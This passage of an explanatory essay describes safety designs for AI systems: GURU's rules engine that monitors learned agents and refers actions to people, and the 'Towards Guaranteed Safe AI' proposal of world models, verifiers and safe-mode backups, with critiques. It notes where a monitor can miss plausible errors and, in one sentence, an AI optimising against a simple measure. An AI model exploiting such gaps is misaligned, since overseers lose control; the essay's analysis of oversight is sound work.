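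Learned agents at all three levels act as primary controllers. A rules engine serves as the monitor and checks each consequential action before it reaches a tool or machine. The verified part is an established method for the task, such as a physics solver or an algorithm that keeps aircraft apart. If an action breaks a rule, the engine can block it, lower its ranking, start a fallback or refer the decision to a person, depending on the severity of the violation.

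In GURU, language models are deliberately limited to translating a person's request into a structured record with units, limits and sources, and helping people review evidence. The rules engine can then reject an impossible altitude or a temperature in the wrong unit. A plausible mistranslation is harder to catch. If an engineer asks for a simulation at Mach 3 and the record contains Mach 2, the rules engine may miss the error if both values are within the limits. GURU therefore also relies on people to approve consequential actions.

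Grosvenor and colleagues measured how much the rules contribute by testing, on 312 aircraft surfaces, how well GURU's computational grids captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's skin. The full system scored 98 percent, compared with 85 percent without the symbolic constraints. Removing two of the learned parts, one at a time, lowered the score more, by 23 and 18 percentage points. The test used an earlier grid generator than the present system.

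The newer workflow raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1 percent to 74 percent, in 100 attempts on unfamiliar aircraft shapes. These results measure the quality of engineering work, where a bad grid wastes computing time but endangers nobody, so they do not show how often the rules engine would stop a dangerous command. GURU has controlled aircraft teams only in simulation. In its design for a small nuclear reactor, the engine would reject any command predicted to make the fuel too hot, but parts of that design remain research targets.

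GURU's approach also depends on having a trustworthy reference to check the learned model against. Well-tested equations for orbits and airflow provide grounds for overriding a model's output, but there is no equivalent for checking an assistant's advice about a family quarrel.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its backup

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest case for this kind of protection. It argues that AI systems in critical roles need quantitative safety guarantees, which testing alone cannot supply. Such a guarantee would require a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

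Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking the world model during operation, because it may be wrong, and disabling the AI if the model's predictions fail. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they want systems that can't safely be switched off to have a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state. A self-driving car's backup would have fewer safety rules than the main system and assume less about its surroundings. They also suggest authorising an AI for a limited period, after which it would have to pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Theirs is a position paper and does not test these proposals.

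The main objection is that nobody may be able to write an adequate world model or safety specification for an open setting. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe relative to the model stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With ten steps a second and an ε of one in a million, that formula guarantees only about a 96.5 percent probability of a safe hour. Guaranteeing aviation's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour would require an ε of about three in a hundred trillion. Someone would also have to justify the value of ε, which is hardest in the unfamiliar situations that motivate the objection.

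Dalrymple and colleagues' second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but a neural network may predict people well without giving engineers a model they can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability. They propose listing a range of things a person might do and proving the system safe for all of them. For a car, the range could include a pedestrian walking in any direction up to a certain speed. People might do a far wider range of things with a chatbot's advice, and a chatbot that had to be safe for all of them might be allowed to say very little.

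Writing the specification is similarly difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harmful" advice is hard to define, because harm depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure may work until an AI starts to optimise for it. But they argue that future AI could help write and criticise specifications, and that a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For instance, engineers can define a collision between two vehicles without defining what it means to recognise every object correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend starting with narrow guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

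Finally, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make a guarantee possible where they are false or unknown. The backup needs fewer assumptions than the main system because "stop without hitting anyone" is much easier to specify than "drive well". It still has to detect where people are, and the Cruise taxi in San Francisco began pulling over after it lost track of the person in front of it.
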